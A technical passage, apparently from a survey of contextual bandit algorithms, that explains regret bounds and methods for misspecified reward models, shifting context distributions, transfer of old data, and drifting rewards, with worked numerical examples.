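When the policy misses large rewards, the data it collects therefore also contain large prediction errors, which the regression algorithm can reduce. Over T rounds, regret is at most of order KT/γ plus γ times the total squared error. That total is at most of order S + ε²T, where S is the error from learning and ε²T is the error that remains even with the best function in F. The regret bound is smallest when γ is about √(KT/(S + ε²T)), which makes it of order √(KTS) + ε√K · T.

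If the model is perfect, γ keeps growing and exploration fades, but if it is misspecified, γ levels off near √K/ε. Ignoring constants, that limit is about 35 for three actions and ε = 0.05, so an action whose predicted reward is 0.1 below the highest keeps a probability of about 15% however long the policy runs.

SquareCB still does poorly in the two-action example because its model ranks the second, worse action first. It plays the better action at most half the time and so loses at least 0.05 a round. The theorem limits the loss only in proportion to ε, which is large here at 0.23.

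The method's main attraction is its generality. *Beyond UCB* gives guarantees under misspecification for any class F that has a good online regression algorithm, one that predicts as the data arrive. Qin and Zhang note that the optimism behind UCB rules, by contrast, can fail to get sublinear regret with general function classes. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends inverse-gap weighting to policies that pick several items at once and see the reward of each, and also covers misspecified models.

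### The price of a wrong linear model

For linear models with d features and any number of actions, the best achievable regret, up to logarithms, is

d√T + ε√d · T.

The first term is the regret from learning d coefficients, and the second is the regret from misspecification. The two are equal at T = d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a million rounds, where each term is 100,000. At a hundred million rounds, the learning term is one million and the misspecification term is ten million. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds before the misspecification term overtakes the learning term.

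Adding features lowers ε but raises d. Suppose 400 features bring ε down to 0.002. After a million rounds, the two terms add up to 440,000, compared with 200,000 for the smaller model. After a hundred million rounds, the larger model has the lower total, 8 million compared with 11 million. These figures ignore constants, so they show how the comparison changes with traffic, but not when a real site should switch.

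With d = 100 features, the factor √d means that a reward model with errors of at most 0.01 can lead a policy to lose 0.1 in reward per round, because the model extrapolates. Suppose 100 actions each have a different feature equal to 1 and all others equal to 0, and one more action has the value 0.1 for every feature. All these feature vectors have length 1. If the reward of each single-feature action is 0.01 above its linear part, least squares adds 0.01 to every coefficient. These errors have the same sign and add up, so the prediction for the mixed action is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d.

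Collecting data more cleverly doesn't avoid this loss in the worst case. When the dimension d is large, the space contains a huge number of unit vectors whose inner products with one another are at most about 1/√d in size, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose each vector is an action, and one action gives a reward of ε√d while the rest give zero. A linear function that points in the direction of the rewarding action predicts ε√d for it and roughly ε or less for the others, so the misspecification level is only about ε. But trying any other action gives zero reward and almost no information about which action is the rewarding one, so a policy has to search the actions more or less one by one.

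Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz derived this loss in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), using an algorithm that needs to know ε. Reducing the loss to that level is comparatively easy. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) cites a result that, with a simulator, a policy within order ε√d of the best can be found using a number of samples polynomial in d/ε.

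Knowing the size of the error also helps when the designer introduces it on purpose. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, replace a changing set of actions with a fixed approximation. They then use an algorithm that drops actions once they look clearly worse than the best, and widen the margin for dropping them by the known size of the approximation error.

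### When nobody knows the level

SquareCB's exploration parameter γ depends on the misspecification level ε. If the guess for ε is too low, exploration fades too soon, and if it is too high, the policy explores more than it needs to. Foster and colleagues point out that estimating ε from the data doesn't seem possible, since its definition contains the true mean rewards.

Their solution is to run about log T copies of a linear version of SquareCB, each tuned to a different guess of the true level (e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on). For a million rounds this makes 13 copies, and if the true level is 0.01, the copy tuned to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, is close enough. A master algorithm, itself a bandit policy, treats the copies as its actions. In each round it draws one copy, that copy chooses the action, and both update on the reward. The scheme builds on CORRAL, an earlier algorithm for combining bandit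 policies.

The master may stop drawing a good copy after a poor start. A rarely drawn copy gets little data, and each of its rewards is divided by the probability of the draw. If that probability has ever been as low as 1/ρ, the copy's regret can grow by a factor of √ρ, which is 10 for a probability of 1%. Foster and colleagues use a master whose regret bound contains a negative term that cancels this increase.

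This cancellation requires the learning term to be known in advance, which rules out the approach for most problems of choosing between models. Here the learning term d√T is the same for every guess, and the misspecification term doesn't grow with ρ, so the master doesn't need ε. The final bound matches the bound for a known misspecification level, apart from logarithmic factors. It also uses the average level and allows contexts to arrive in any order fixed in advance, though the mean rewards have to stay constant.

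### Reverting to a safe policy

Safe-FALCON, from *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, runs only one policy and watches for signs that its model is failing:

1. It works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch it fits a model to the previous epoch's data and then chooses actions by inverse-gap weighting.
2. After each epoch it computes a cautious estimate of what that epoch's policy earns, equal to the average reward minus a margin for chance. For epoch 12 with 4,096 rounds, an average of 0.70 and a confidence parameter of 0.05, the margin is about 0.03 and the estimate is 0.67.
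3. At regular checks it multiplies the best cautious estimate so far by the number of rounds and subtracts the most that learning should have cost under realizability. It compares the total reward with this floor.
4. If the total falls below the floor, it stops learning for good and goes back to the policy with the best cautious estimate.

Model error does little harm in early epochs, because they explore a lot. It becomes harmful once exploration falls below the level of misspecification, but by then Safe-FALCON has already recorded a decent policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the extra loss per round is at most of order √(KB), where B is the mean squared error of the best model under the least favourable way of collecting data that the class allows. They also construct problems on which any method that chooses through models in F has an extra loss of at least that order.

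In a simulation of the step-shaped example, Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after epoch 12 and switched to a safe policy. Each run's regret per round then stayed at the level its safe policy had reached. The paper leaves open how to keep experimenting after the switch. A policy that has stopped learning also cannot adapt if the rewards change later.

Their other algorithm, Epsilon-FALCON, addresses the lopsided data by devoting a fixed share of each epoch to uniformly random choices. It then fits the rest of the data using only models that also fit the random part well. In the step-shaped example, this rules out the flat line at 1. The random rounds add regret in proportion to their share, and the regret bound is good only if the operator has a rough idea of the model error when choosing that share.

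### Fitting no reward model at all

A policy-class method compares whole policies on inverse-propensity-weighted rewards, much as EXP4 does, so it avoids the wrong reward model. In the two-action example, "always the first action" gets an estimate near 0.6 and "always the second" gets one near 0.5. These estimates don't use the feature, so the method chooses the first action.

However, as Foster and colleagues stress, these guarantees are relative to the best policy in the class, while the bounds for misspecified reward models are relative to the best policy of any kind. If the class contains only bad policies, an algorithm can have low regret and still perform badly. These methods can also be hard to compute. ILTCB, a leading example, requires solving classification problems that are generally intractable to solve exactly, so implementations rely on shortcuts. Online Cover, a simplified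 version that keeps only a fixed number of policies, has no known guarantee, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

The methods differ most in what they assume. The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and the part of regret that fades with time. In the Epsilon-FALCON row, b is the best model's mean squared error under uniformly random choices.

| Method | What it assumes | Lasting loss per round |
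|---|---|---|
| SquareCB | Online regression and a known level ε | ε√K |
| SquareCB copies under a master | Online regression, level unknown | Average level × √d |
| Epsilon-FALCON | Independent contexts, a convex model class and a rough idea of b | K^(4/5) · b^(2/5) |
| Safe-FALCON | Independent contexts and ordinary regression with a known error rate | √(KB) |
| ILTCB | Independent contexts, a classification solver and a good policy in the class | None against the best policy in the class |

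### Wrong values that still rank actions correctly

Linear bounds describe the worst case, and many misspecified problems are much easier. Suppose the features in the two-action example are swapped, so that the action with reward 0.6 has feature 2 and the action with reward 0.5 has feature 1. The first action is now fitted by θ = 0.3 and the second by θ = 0.5. The least-squares estimate always lies between these values, and every value in that range ranks the better action first. The policy therefore makes no lasting mistake, even though the misspecification level ε is about 0.13, which is larger than the gap of 0.1 between the actions.

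Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, turn this observation into a general condition for linear models with d features. For any d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent, one set of coefficients fits their true mean rewards exactly. The problem is robust if every such solution ranks the truly best action first. This is enough because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact solutions, whatever mix of actions produced the data. If all the solutions favour the same action, any weighted average of them does too.

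For robust problems, Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order √T for unmodified LinUCB and for unmodified epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate of 1/√t. The guarantee doesn't depend on ε, but it requires some slack so that small errors in the estimated means don't change the ranking. Earlier positive results required the misspecification to be small compared with the gaps between actions, a condition the swapped example violates.

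In contextual bandits, the condition covers every combination of context and action, and the fitted coefficients must give the right choice in every context. The step-shaped example fails this condition because two contexts above 0.5 are enough to fit the step-shaped action's line, and they give the flat line at 1 that misled LinUCB. It is therefore not enough for the model to rank actions well when fitted to random data, because the policy's choices will change the data.

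This result may partly explain why LinUCB often works in practice when rewards aren't linear, but it is hard to turn into a safety check. Even without contexts, 50 actions with 10 features allow about ten billion sets of 10 actions. The condition also depends on the true mean reward of every action, and an operator who knew those rewards could pick the best action without fitting a model.

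## Shifts in which contexts arrive

A policy's choices change which contexts each action's data come from, which can cause errors in a misspecified model. The mix of contexts can also change for outside reasons, such as when a site gains a new audience or a hospital starts to see older patients. In a context shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of contexts changes from P(x) to Q(x), but each action's reward distribution in a given context stays the same. The definition excludes changes in those reward distributions and changes in contexts caused by the policy's actions.

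Many context shifts are harmless. If the share of phone visitors to the news site rises from half to 90%, the best policy still shows sports to phone visitors and politics to desktop visitors. A site with accurate click estimates for both devices has nothing to relearn. Its click rate rises from 4.5% to 4.9% only because phone visitors click more. In general, a shift does no harm if the model is realizable and its estimates are accurate wherever the new contexts fall.

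If the site doesn't record the device, the same kind of shift looks like a change in rewards. With half the visitors on phones, sports gets 3.5% and politics 3%. With 10% on phones, sports gets 2.3% and politics 3.8%, although no visitor's tastes have changed. Recording the device may not be enough if the site chooses only among simple policies, because the best of those can change with the mix of contexts. Blanchet, Si and colleagues point out in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) that operators often restrict themselves to simple policies, such as small decision trees, to keep them interpretable or fair.

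### Thin coverage and misplaced fits

A policy can do badly when contexts that used to be rare become common, because it has little data on them. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of educated women in their fifties or older who live in rural areas. If this group makes up 1% of a shop's customers, and the policy recommends a product to them that sells 20 percentage points less often than the best one, the mistake reduces sales by an average of 0.002 per customer, which is hard to notice. In a new market where the group makes up 30% of customers, the same mistake reduces sales by 0.06 per customer.

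A model can also fit the old contexts well and the new ones badly. Suppose an action's true mean reward in context x is x², and the learner fits a straight line to data with x uniform between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, while the true mean is 4. If another action always gives a reward of 2, the policy picks that one and gets 2 less than it could have on average.

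More data from the old range doesn't help, and neither does LinUCB's bonus, which accounts for noise but not for a wrong model. With α = 1, after 10,000 trials of the first action at x between 0 and 1, the bonus at x = 2 is about 0.05, which brings the index to 1.89, still below 2.

If x moves to the range from 1 to 2, a line fitted to random data from that range is 3x − 2.17, which leads to the right choice almost everywhere in the range. But a policy using the old line never collects such data. It predicts less than 2 for the first action throughout the range, so it always plays the rival and loses an average of 0.55 per round. The context shift has started a data loop, which the policy can escape only by exploring.

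### The cost of a bounded density ratio

Qin and Zhang prove a guarantee for contexts that shift within limits. They assume a base distribution D and a number A ≥ 1 such that, in every round, the probability of each context lies between D(x)/A and A · D(x). If the share of phones varies between 25% and 75%, a base share of 50% gives A = 2. If it varies between 5% and 95%, A is 10. For K actions and a finite class F that contains the true reward function, regret after T rounds is then at most of order

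√(A³ · K · T · log|F|),

up to logarithmic factors. Compared with a stable mix, where A = 1, the bound is 2.8 times as large for A = 2 and 32 times as large for A = 10. Getting the same bound on regret per round takes A³ times as many rounds, which is 8 times as many for A = 2 and 1,000 times as many for A = 10.

The factor comes from two steps in the proof. Like FALCON+, the algorithm fits its model to the previous epoch's data. A model's average squared error can be up to A times larger under the base mix than under the mix that the data came from. Regret under the base mix is at most of order KT/γ + γ · A · log|F|, where γ is again the parameter that reduces exploration. The best γ makes this √(A · K · T · log|F|). Converting this bound to one for the contexts that actually arrived multiplies it by another factor of A.

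This is an upper bound, so the actual figure may be lower. But the best γ depends on A, so the operator needs to know in advance how much the mix of contexts can change. The guarantee also gives no useful limit if some contexts are possible on one day and impossible on another, as in the move from the range 0 to 1 to the range 1 to 2, because A is then infinite.

SquareCB's regret bound contains no A because it assumes a regression algorithm that predicts well on whatever contexts arrive. Qin and Zhang assume only ordinary regression on a batch of data, which is easier to obtain. To their knowledge, theirs is the first guarantee for this kind of algorithm when contexts come from more than one distribution.

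### Reusing data from another population

When a hospital starts treating a new group of patients, the value of its existing records depends on how well they cover the new patients' contexts. Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, measure this coverage with a transfer exponent s. For every box of contexts with side length r, the probability that an old context falls in the box must be at least a constant times r^s times the probability that a new one does. A larger s allows the old data to be sparser where new contexts are common.

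Suppose contexts have a single feature x between 0 and 1, uniform in the new contexts and with density 3x² in the old ones, so s = 2. A tenth of the new contexts fall below 0.1, but only one in a thousand of the old ones do. The ratio of new to old density grows without limit near 0, so the guarantee based on A doesn't apply, but the old data still have some value.

Suk and Kpotufe assume that similar contexts have similar mean rewards, but they don't assume a particular model such as a line. Ignoring constants and logarithms, n old rounds are then worth

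n^((2 + α + d)/(2 + α + d + s))

new rounds. Here d is the dimension of the new contexts, and α is larger when near-ties between the two best actions are rarer. The table takes d = 1 and α = 1, with a million old rounds followed by 10,000 new ones.

| Transfer exponent s | Worth of the old data, in new rounds | Regret over the new rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 71 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 95 |
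| No old data | 0 | 100 |

Old data can mislead a policy even if every old reward is still valid. Methods in this setting usually divide the contexts into bins and average each action's rewards within a bin. Wide bins mix people who differ too much, while narrow bins hold too little data. After a million rounds, a standard rule gives bins about 0.06 wide if the contexts vary in three dimensions and 0.01 wide if they vary in only one. A policy that learned its bin width from a population that varies in three dimensions would therefore use bins that are too coarse for one that varies in a single dimension.

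The policy that Suk and Kpotufe propose chooses a width for each visitor separately:

1. It looks at a series of nested bins around the visitor's context, each half as wide as the one before, and counts all earlier visitors in each bin.
2. It selects the narrowest bin whose width is at least about 1/√n, where n is the count. Leaving out constants, a bin of width 1/8 needs 64 earlier visitors and a bin of width 1/16 needs 256.
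3. It drops every action whose average reward in that bin is clearly below the best, along with any action that it has already dropped in a wider bin around it.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random.

The counts include both old and new visitors, so the policy doesn't require the time or size of the shift as an input. It uses wide bins and rules out few actions where earlier visitors were rare. Its regret after the shift matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with three actions and two-dimensional contexts, old data reduced regret, but the benefit shrank as the transfer exponent grew.

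In that analysis, the same policy collects both the old and new data. But a hospital that inherits another hospital's records did not choose the treatments those patients received. Cai, Cai and Li (2022) study this case in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*. They use an exploration coefficient κ, which is the number of actions times the lowest probability with which the old policy chose any action in any relevant context. In their regret bound, n old records count as only κn.

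Suppose there are three treatments, and doctors gave one of them to a certain kind of patient only 1% of the time. Then κ is 0.03, and 100,000 records count as 3,000 even if both hospitals see the same mix of patients. If the doctors never gave that treatment to such patients, κ is 0 and the records add nothing to the guarantee. Cai and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this rate in the worst case. But in practice, these records can still help with the patients for whom doctors tried every treatment.

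All these results assume that each action has the same mean reward in both populations, given the context. If the mean rewards differ, a large set of old records can do more harm than a small one. Suppose one action succeeded at a rate of 0.6 in 10,000 old trials but has a rate of 0.4 in the new population, while a second action has a rate of 0.5 in both. A greedy policy that pools old and new data keeps choosing the first action for about 10,000 new trials, and so loses about 1,000 successes compared with always choosing the second. A policy that ignores the old records and tries each action 500 times loses about 50 successes, then almost always picks the better action.

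The operator cannot tell from the old data that people with the same recorded features will behave differently in a new market. Blanchet and colleagues describe young, educated Americans who store their files in the cloud, while people with the same recorded features in another country prefer flash drives because privacy rules differ. A few random trials in the new market would reveal the difference, but the operator has to choose an initial policy before those results arrive.

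### Preparing for the worst nearby population

Blanchet and colleagues argue that starting from scratch in a new market wastes the old data, and that a poor initial policy may drive customers away before it has learned much. They propose distributionally robust policy learning, which chooses the policy with the highest mean reward under the worst distribution close to the old one. The distribution covers contexts and rewards together, so the method allows for shifts in both.

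Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q and an old distribution P, this is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when the two are equal, and the operator sets a radius δ as its upper limit. The worst mean reward of a policy within that radius is the largest value, over all λ > 0, of

−λ · log E[exp(−reward/λ)] − λδ,

where E is the average that the policy would get in the old population. The search involves only the single number λ, however many contexts there are.

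With δ = 0.1, the best λ for an action that succeeds 80 times in 100 is about 1.04, which gives each success a weight of exp(−1/1.04), or 0.38, relative to a failure. The 80 successes then count as about 31 against 20 failures, so the worst success rate is about 0.60. If a second action always gives a reward of 0.7, its worst value is also 0.7, because reweighting identical rewards doesn't change their average. The robust policy therefore picks the second action, even though the first had the higher average reward in the old population.

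When the data come from an old log, Blanchet and colleagues estimate this worst value for each policy in a class and choose the policy with the highest estimate. With n records, the gap between the worst value of the chosen policy and that of the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

The right radius is hard to choose, and a large one makes the policy overly conservative. In the example, the robust choice switches to the second action at a radius of about 0.028, but few operators could say whether a new market lies 0.02 or 0.05 away from the old one. If nothing changes, choosing the second action loses 0.1 per round.

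Blanchet and colleagues give two ways to choose the radius. An operator with data from several places can estimate it from the differences between them, as the paper does with voter turnout in different cities in a 2006 Michigan primary election. This works if the new place differs from the old ones in similar ways. Otherwise, the operator can decide how large a drop from the value without any shift is acceptable, compute the best worst-case value for many radii, and take the largest radius that stays within that limit. In the example, an allowed drop of 0.06 gives a radius of about 0.01, at which the worst-case success rate is 0.74 and the policy still chooses the first action.

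The budget replaces an unknown fact about the new market with a decision about acceptable losses, which a manager can at least discuss. But it does not make the shift the policy guards against more likely to occur. The KL divergence also becomes infinite when the new population contains contexts or rewards that never occur in the old one. So if the second action yields a reward of 0.5 in the new market, no finite radius would have covered that shift, and the robust policy would have chosen that action because it looked safe.

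### Drifting contexts that affect only the noise

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) studies contexts whose distribution changes repeatedly. The main example is a group of farmers who test treatments over many seasons and value the results differently, with some caring more about stable yields than high ones. Every choice the policy makes must also do nearly as well as a baseline, such as current practice. The paper assumes that the context affects how noisy an outcome is but not its mean, so each farmer's best treatment never changes.

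This assumption rules out both dangers above, but some results can still be much noisier than others. If the noise variance is 100 times larger in a stormy season, a result from that season carries a hundredth of the information. The algorithm, Dri-MED, divides each result by its noise level, which must be known, before fitting a linear model. It then draws treatments at random, with lower probabilities for those that look clearly worse than the best or seem likely to fall below the baseline. The worst-case regret bound is of order d√(vT) for d features, where v is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. A ratio of 100 makes this bound ten times as large as it is with constant noise.

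Das and colleagues tested Dri-MED on synthetic data with 10 users, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes, averaging over 128 runs. In one setting the noise grew steadily, and in another it rose and fell periodically. In both settings, the best of four standard linear methods had about ten times as much regret as Dri-MED. Dri-MED soon stopped choosing actions that fell short of the baseline, while the others kept choosing them. The others ignored both the drift and the users' preferences, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of handling drift.

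Constant means are plausible in some applications. If each farmer also grows an untreated plot, the recorded outcome can be the difference between the two plots, which removes any weather effect common to both. But if a drought makes one treatment better and another worse, the difference still depends on the weather. Das and colleagues call the assumption of constant means the main limitation of their work.

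## Rewards that change over time

Dri-MED depends on each farmer's best treatment staying the same, but in many applications the best action changes. In reward drift, an action's mean reward in a given context changes for reasons outside the policy. Shoppers may accept higher prices in December, for example, and a company may update a language model without changing its name. (If the policy itself causes the change, its regret needs a different benchmark.)

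A policy built for fixed rewards reacts to changes more slowly the longer it has run. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.6 and another 0.4. After 100,000 rounds, UCB1 tries the second action about once every 1,300 rounds, and after a million, about once every 16,000. If the second action's mean then jumps to 0.8, the policy can lose about 3,000 rewards before it next tries that action, and if that trial fails, there is another long delay before the next one. A greedy policy that has dropped the second action never tries it again, so it never detects the change.

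### Three measures of drift

Researchers describe the amount of drift over T rounds in three main ways:

- The number of changes, M, counts the rounds in which any action's mean reward differs from the round before.
- The number of changes of the best action, S, counts only the rounds in which a different action becomes best.
- The path length, P, adds up the distances that the reward parameters move: P = ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_{T−1}‖. In a linear model, θₜ is the coefficient vector in round t. Without contexts, it can simply list the mean rewards of the actions.

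The table applies them to two actions over 10,000 rounds.

| What happens | M | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action stays at 0.6 while the other switches between 0.3 and 0.4 every 100 rounds | 99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| The first action falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in one step while the other stays at 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The first action makes the same fall in equal steps, one per round | 9,999 | 1 | 0.4 |
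| The two actions swap means of 0.500 and 0.501 every 100 rounds | 99 | 99 | 0.14 |

Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) object in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that M can be far too pessimistic. With K actions and M changes, the best possible regret is of order √(K(M+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. For the first row, this formula gives about 1,400 lost rewards, although a good policy has nothing to relearn. Replacing M with S gives about 140.

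The other two measures can also mislead. S is 99 in the last row, although even a policy that always picks the wrong action loses only 10 rewards in total. Path length reflects how small those swaps are, but it also counts the harmless movements of the worse action in the first row.

### Dynamic regret and its benchmark

A benchmark that uses one fixed action is too easy when rewards drift. If one action has a mean of 0.8 in the first half of the rounds and 0.2 in the second, and another action does the reverse, each averages 0.5. A policy that earns 0.5 a round then has no regret against the best fixed action, although switching once would have earned 0.8. Dynamic regret therefore compares the policy with the best action in each round:

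D(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a | xₜ) − μₜ(aₜ | xₜ) ],

where μₜ(a | x) is the mean reward of action a in context x during round t. In this example, the policy that earns 0.5 a round has a dynamic regret of 0.3 per round.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that this benchmark can be impossible to approach. In their example, one action has a mean reward of 0.8, and a fair coin flip in each round sets the other action's mean to 0 or 1. The best action earns 0.8 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, so the benchmark averages 0.9 per round. But a learner must choose before seeing the flip, and past flips don't help predict the next one, so the second action earns the learner only 0.5 on average. Always choosing the first action is therefore optimal, yet its dynamic regret stays at an average of 0.1 per round.

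The example also undermines the usual definition of drift. We can also describe the second action as having a fixed mean of 0.5 and noisy rewards. Its rewards are exactly the same under this description, but the path length is zero instead of about T/2.

Liu and colleagues propose a definition that uses only the rewards. A problem is stationary if, for any list of actions, each played in a different round, the joint distribution of the resulting rewards is the same whichever rounds the learner uses. The coin-flip example is stationary by this definition.

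Liu and colleagues also define a more general regret, in which the analyst chooses what information the benchmark may use. If it may use the current mean rewards, this is dynamic regret. They recommend a benchmark that uses the past rewards of all actions, including those the learner didn't choose, and picks the action with the highest expected reward in the next round. In the coin-flip example, this benchmark earns 0.8, so always choosing the first action has no regret.

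Dynamic regret is more informative when the means change slowly. In a second version of the example, a new coin flip sets the second action's mean with probability q each round, and otherwise the mean stays the same. The last column below gives the highest long-run average reward for a learner that knows q and chooses when to test the second action.

| q | Dynamic benchmark | Benchmark using past rewards | Best a learner can earn |
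|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.838 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With q = 0.001, the second action keeps its mean for 2,000 rounds on average. The best learner tests it about every 130 rounds and stays with it until it fails. This learner's dynamic regret is 0.006 per round, so a policy with a regret of 0.05 has room to improve. When q is 0.25 or more, testing the second action loses more reward than it gains, and no learner can get its dynamic regret below 0.1.

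Weak regret, another common measure, compares the learner with the action that has the best long-run average. That benchmark is 0.8 in every row of the table, so the best learner in the first row beats it by almost 0.1 per round and has negative weak regret. A policy can therefore have zero weak regret and still be far from optimal.

### How much to forget

Most policies for drifting rewards give old data less influence. A sliding window does this by averaging only the rewards from the last w rounds. A shorter window keeps the average more current but makes it noisier.

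Suppose the policy plays an action in every round, the rewards are 0 or 1 with a mean near one half, and the mean moves steadily by 0.001 per round. The average of the last w rewards has a standard error of about 0.5/√w. It also lags behind the current mean by about 0.001 × w/2, because those rewards are about w/2 rounds old on average.

| Window (rounds) | Standard error | Lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
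| 25 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.113 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

A window of 63 rounds gives the smallest sum. Without drift, the longest possible window would be best, so a short window increases estimation error to protect against drift that may not occur. The error is larger for actions that the policy seldom plays. An action with a propensity of 5% has only about five trials in a window of 100 rounds, which raises its standard error to about 0.22.

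Discounting multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor γ in each round. For an action played every round, γ = 0.98 gives nearly the same standard error and lag as a window of 100 rounds. Discounting needs less memory, because the policy can update a running total without storing individual rewards. But 100 rounds after a sudden change, the window contains no rewards from before the change, while with γ = 0.98 those rewards still have 13% of the weight.

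A third option is to restart the policy at fixed intervals. This works with any bandit algorithm, including those that store more complex statistics than averages. But each restart discards recent rewards that are still valid, and the policy has to explore every action again.

All three methods need a setting that suits the drift, such as a window length, a discount factor or a restart interval. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that a sliding-window version of UCB gets close to the best rate in M if the operator knows M in advance. EXP3.S, a version of EXP3 for problems in which the best action changes, can get the corresponding rate in M or in S if the operator knows the number it is tuned for.

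### Testing discarded actions again

Forgetting old rewards on a schedule wastes data when nothing has changed. A policy can instead test for changes and restart only when it finds evidence of one. It can detect a decline in the action it is playing from the rewards it already collects, but it can detect an improvement in a discarded action only by trying that action again.

ArmSwitch, the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, schedules these trials at random. It extends AdSwitch, an earlier algorithm that was the first to get near-optimal regret without knowing M. ArmSwitch divides time into episodes and works as follows:

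1. At the start of an episode, every action is in a "good" set, and the policy picks among them at random.
2. When the data show that an action was worse than another in at least one round of the episode, the policy moves it to a "bad" set.
3. In each round, the policy may start a test of a bad action. For each size ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it does so with probability ε√(s/(KT)), where s is the number of the episode. A test for size ε includes about 1/ε² trials of the action, unless the data show sooner that the action is still worse.
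4. When the good set is empty, every action has been worse than another at some point in the episode. The best action must therefore have changed, and the policy starts a new episode with all actions in the good set.

With three actions and a million rounds, a test of about four trials starts roughly every 3,500 rounds for each bad action during the first episode, and a test of about a thousand trials starts roughly every 55,000 rounds. The short tests can detect only large improvements, so detecting small ones requires the long tests.

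The formula in step 3 makes the expected loss from waiting the same for an improvement of any size. If a bad action becomes better than the rest by ε, the policy loses ε per round until it starts a suitable test. The average wait is √(KT/s)/ε rounds, so the expected loss during the wait is √(KT/s). In the example, this is about 1,700 rewards in the first episode. These losses add up to about 2√(KT(S+1)) over S + 1 episodes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a regret bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the policy to know S.

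Mean rewards can change in any way during an episode, so one action might have a higher average reward than another only because most of its trials came when rewards were generally high. ArmSwitch therefore compares the actions' total rewards over the same rounds, correcting for how likely the policy was to choose each action. It requires the number of rounds T in advance, and its guarantee doesn't cover contextual bandits or rewards that change in response to the policy's choices.

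### Tuning without knowing the drift

A policy can also learn how fast to forget. Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu introduced bandit-over-bandit, which runs one policy on top of another. The lower policy chooses actions with a sliding window. The upper policy picks a window length from a short list for each stretch of time and treats the total reward over that stretch as the reward for its choice. The method can also tune a discount factor or a restart interval.

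The upper policy learns slowly because it gets only one result per stretch. With a million rounds and stretches of 1,000, it makes 1,000 choices, each with a total reward of up to 1,000. An algorithm such as EXP3 has regret of about the square root of the number of choices times the largest possible reward per choice. This is about 32,000, or T^(3/4) for T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

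MASTER, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo introduced in 2021, turns an algorithm for fixed rewards into one for drifting rewards. In the version that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe, it runs UCB1 on several time scales and restarts when it detects a change. A short run has no old data, so it tries actions that a longer run now rarely takes. If the short run earns clearly more than should be possible given the longer run's data, those data must be out of date. MASTER needs no measure of drift in advance, but the algorithm it builds on must have a suitable guarantee when rewards are nearly constant.

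| Method | What the operator needs in advance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Window, discounting or fixed restarts | An estimate of the amount of drift | Discards valid data when rewards are stable |
| EXP3.S | M or S | A wrong number weakens the guarantee |
| AdSwitch | No measure of drift | Its bound grows with changes that don't affect the best action |
| ArmSwitch | The number of rounds | Doesn't use contexts |
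| Bandit-over-bandit | A list of candidate settings | Adds regret of order T^(3/4) |
| MASTER | An algorithm with a suitable guarantee | Its linear version has a proof only for a fixed set of actions |

### Drift as model error

In many applications, the available actions change from round to round. An advertising site, for example, may have to stop showing an ad to a visitor who has seen it three times. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) handle such problems by treating drift as a kind of model misspecification.

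One approach is to divide the rounds into blocks of length Δ and restart the policy at the beginning of each block. The analysis compares the true coefficients θₜ in a block with those from its first round. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the rewards predicted by the initial coefficients differ from the true expected rewards by at most P_block, the path length within the block. A linear model with fixed coefficients therefore describes the block with a misspecification level ε of at most P_block.

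The regret bound for a misspecified linear model then applies to each block. Leaving out the number of features and logarithmic factors, regret in a block is at most of order √Δ + Δ · P_block. There are T/Δ blocks, and their path lengths add up to at most P, so the total is

(T/Δ) · √Δ + Δ · P = T/√Δ + Δ · P.

The first term is the regret from relearning in every block, and the second is the regret from using outdated coefficients. The two are equal when Δ = (T/P)^(2/3), and each is then T^(2/3) · P^(1/3).

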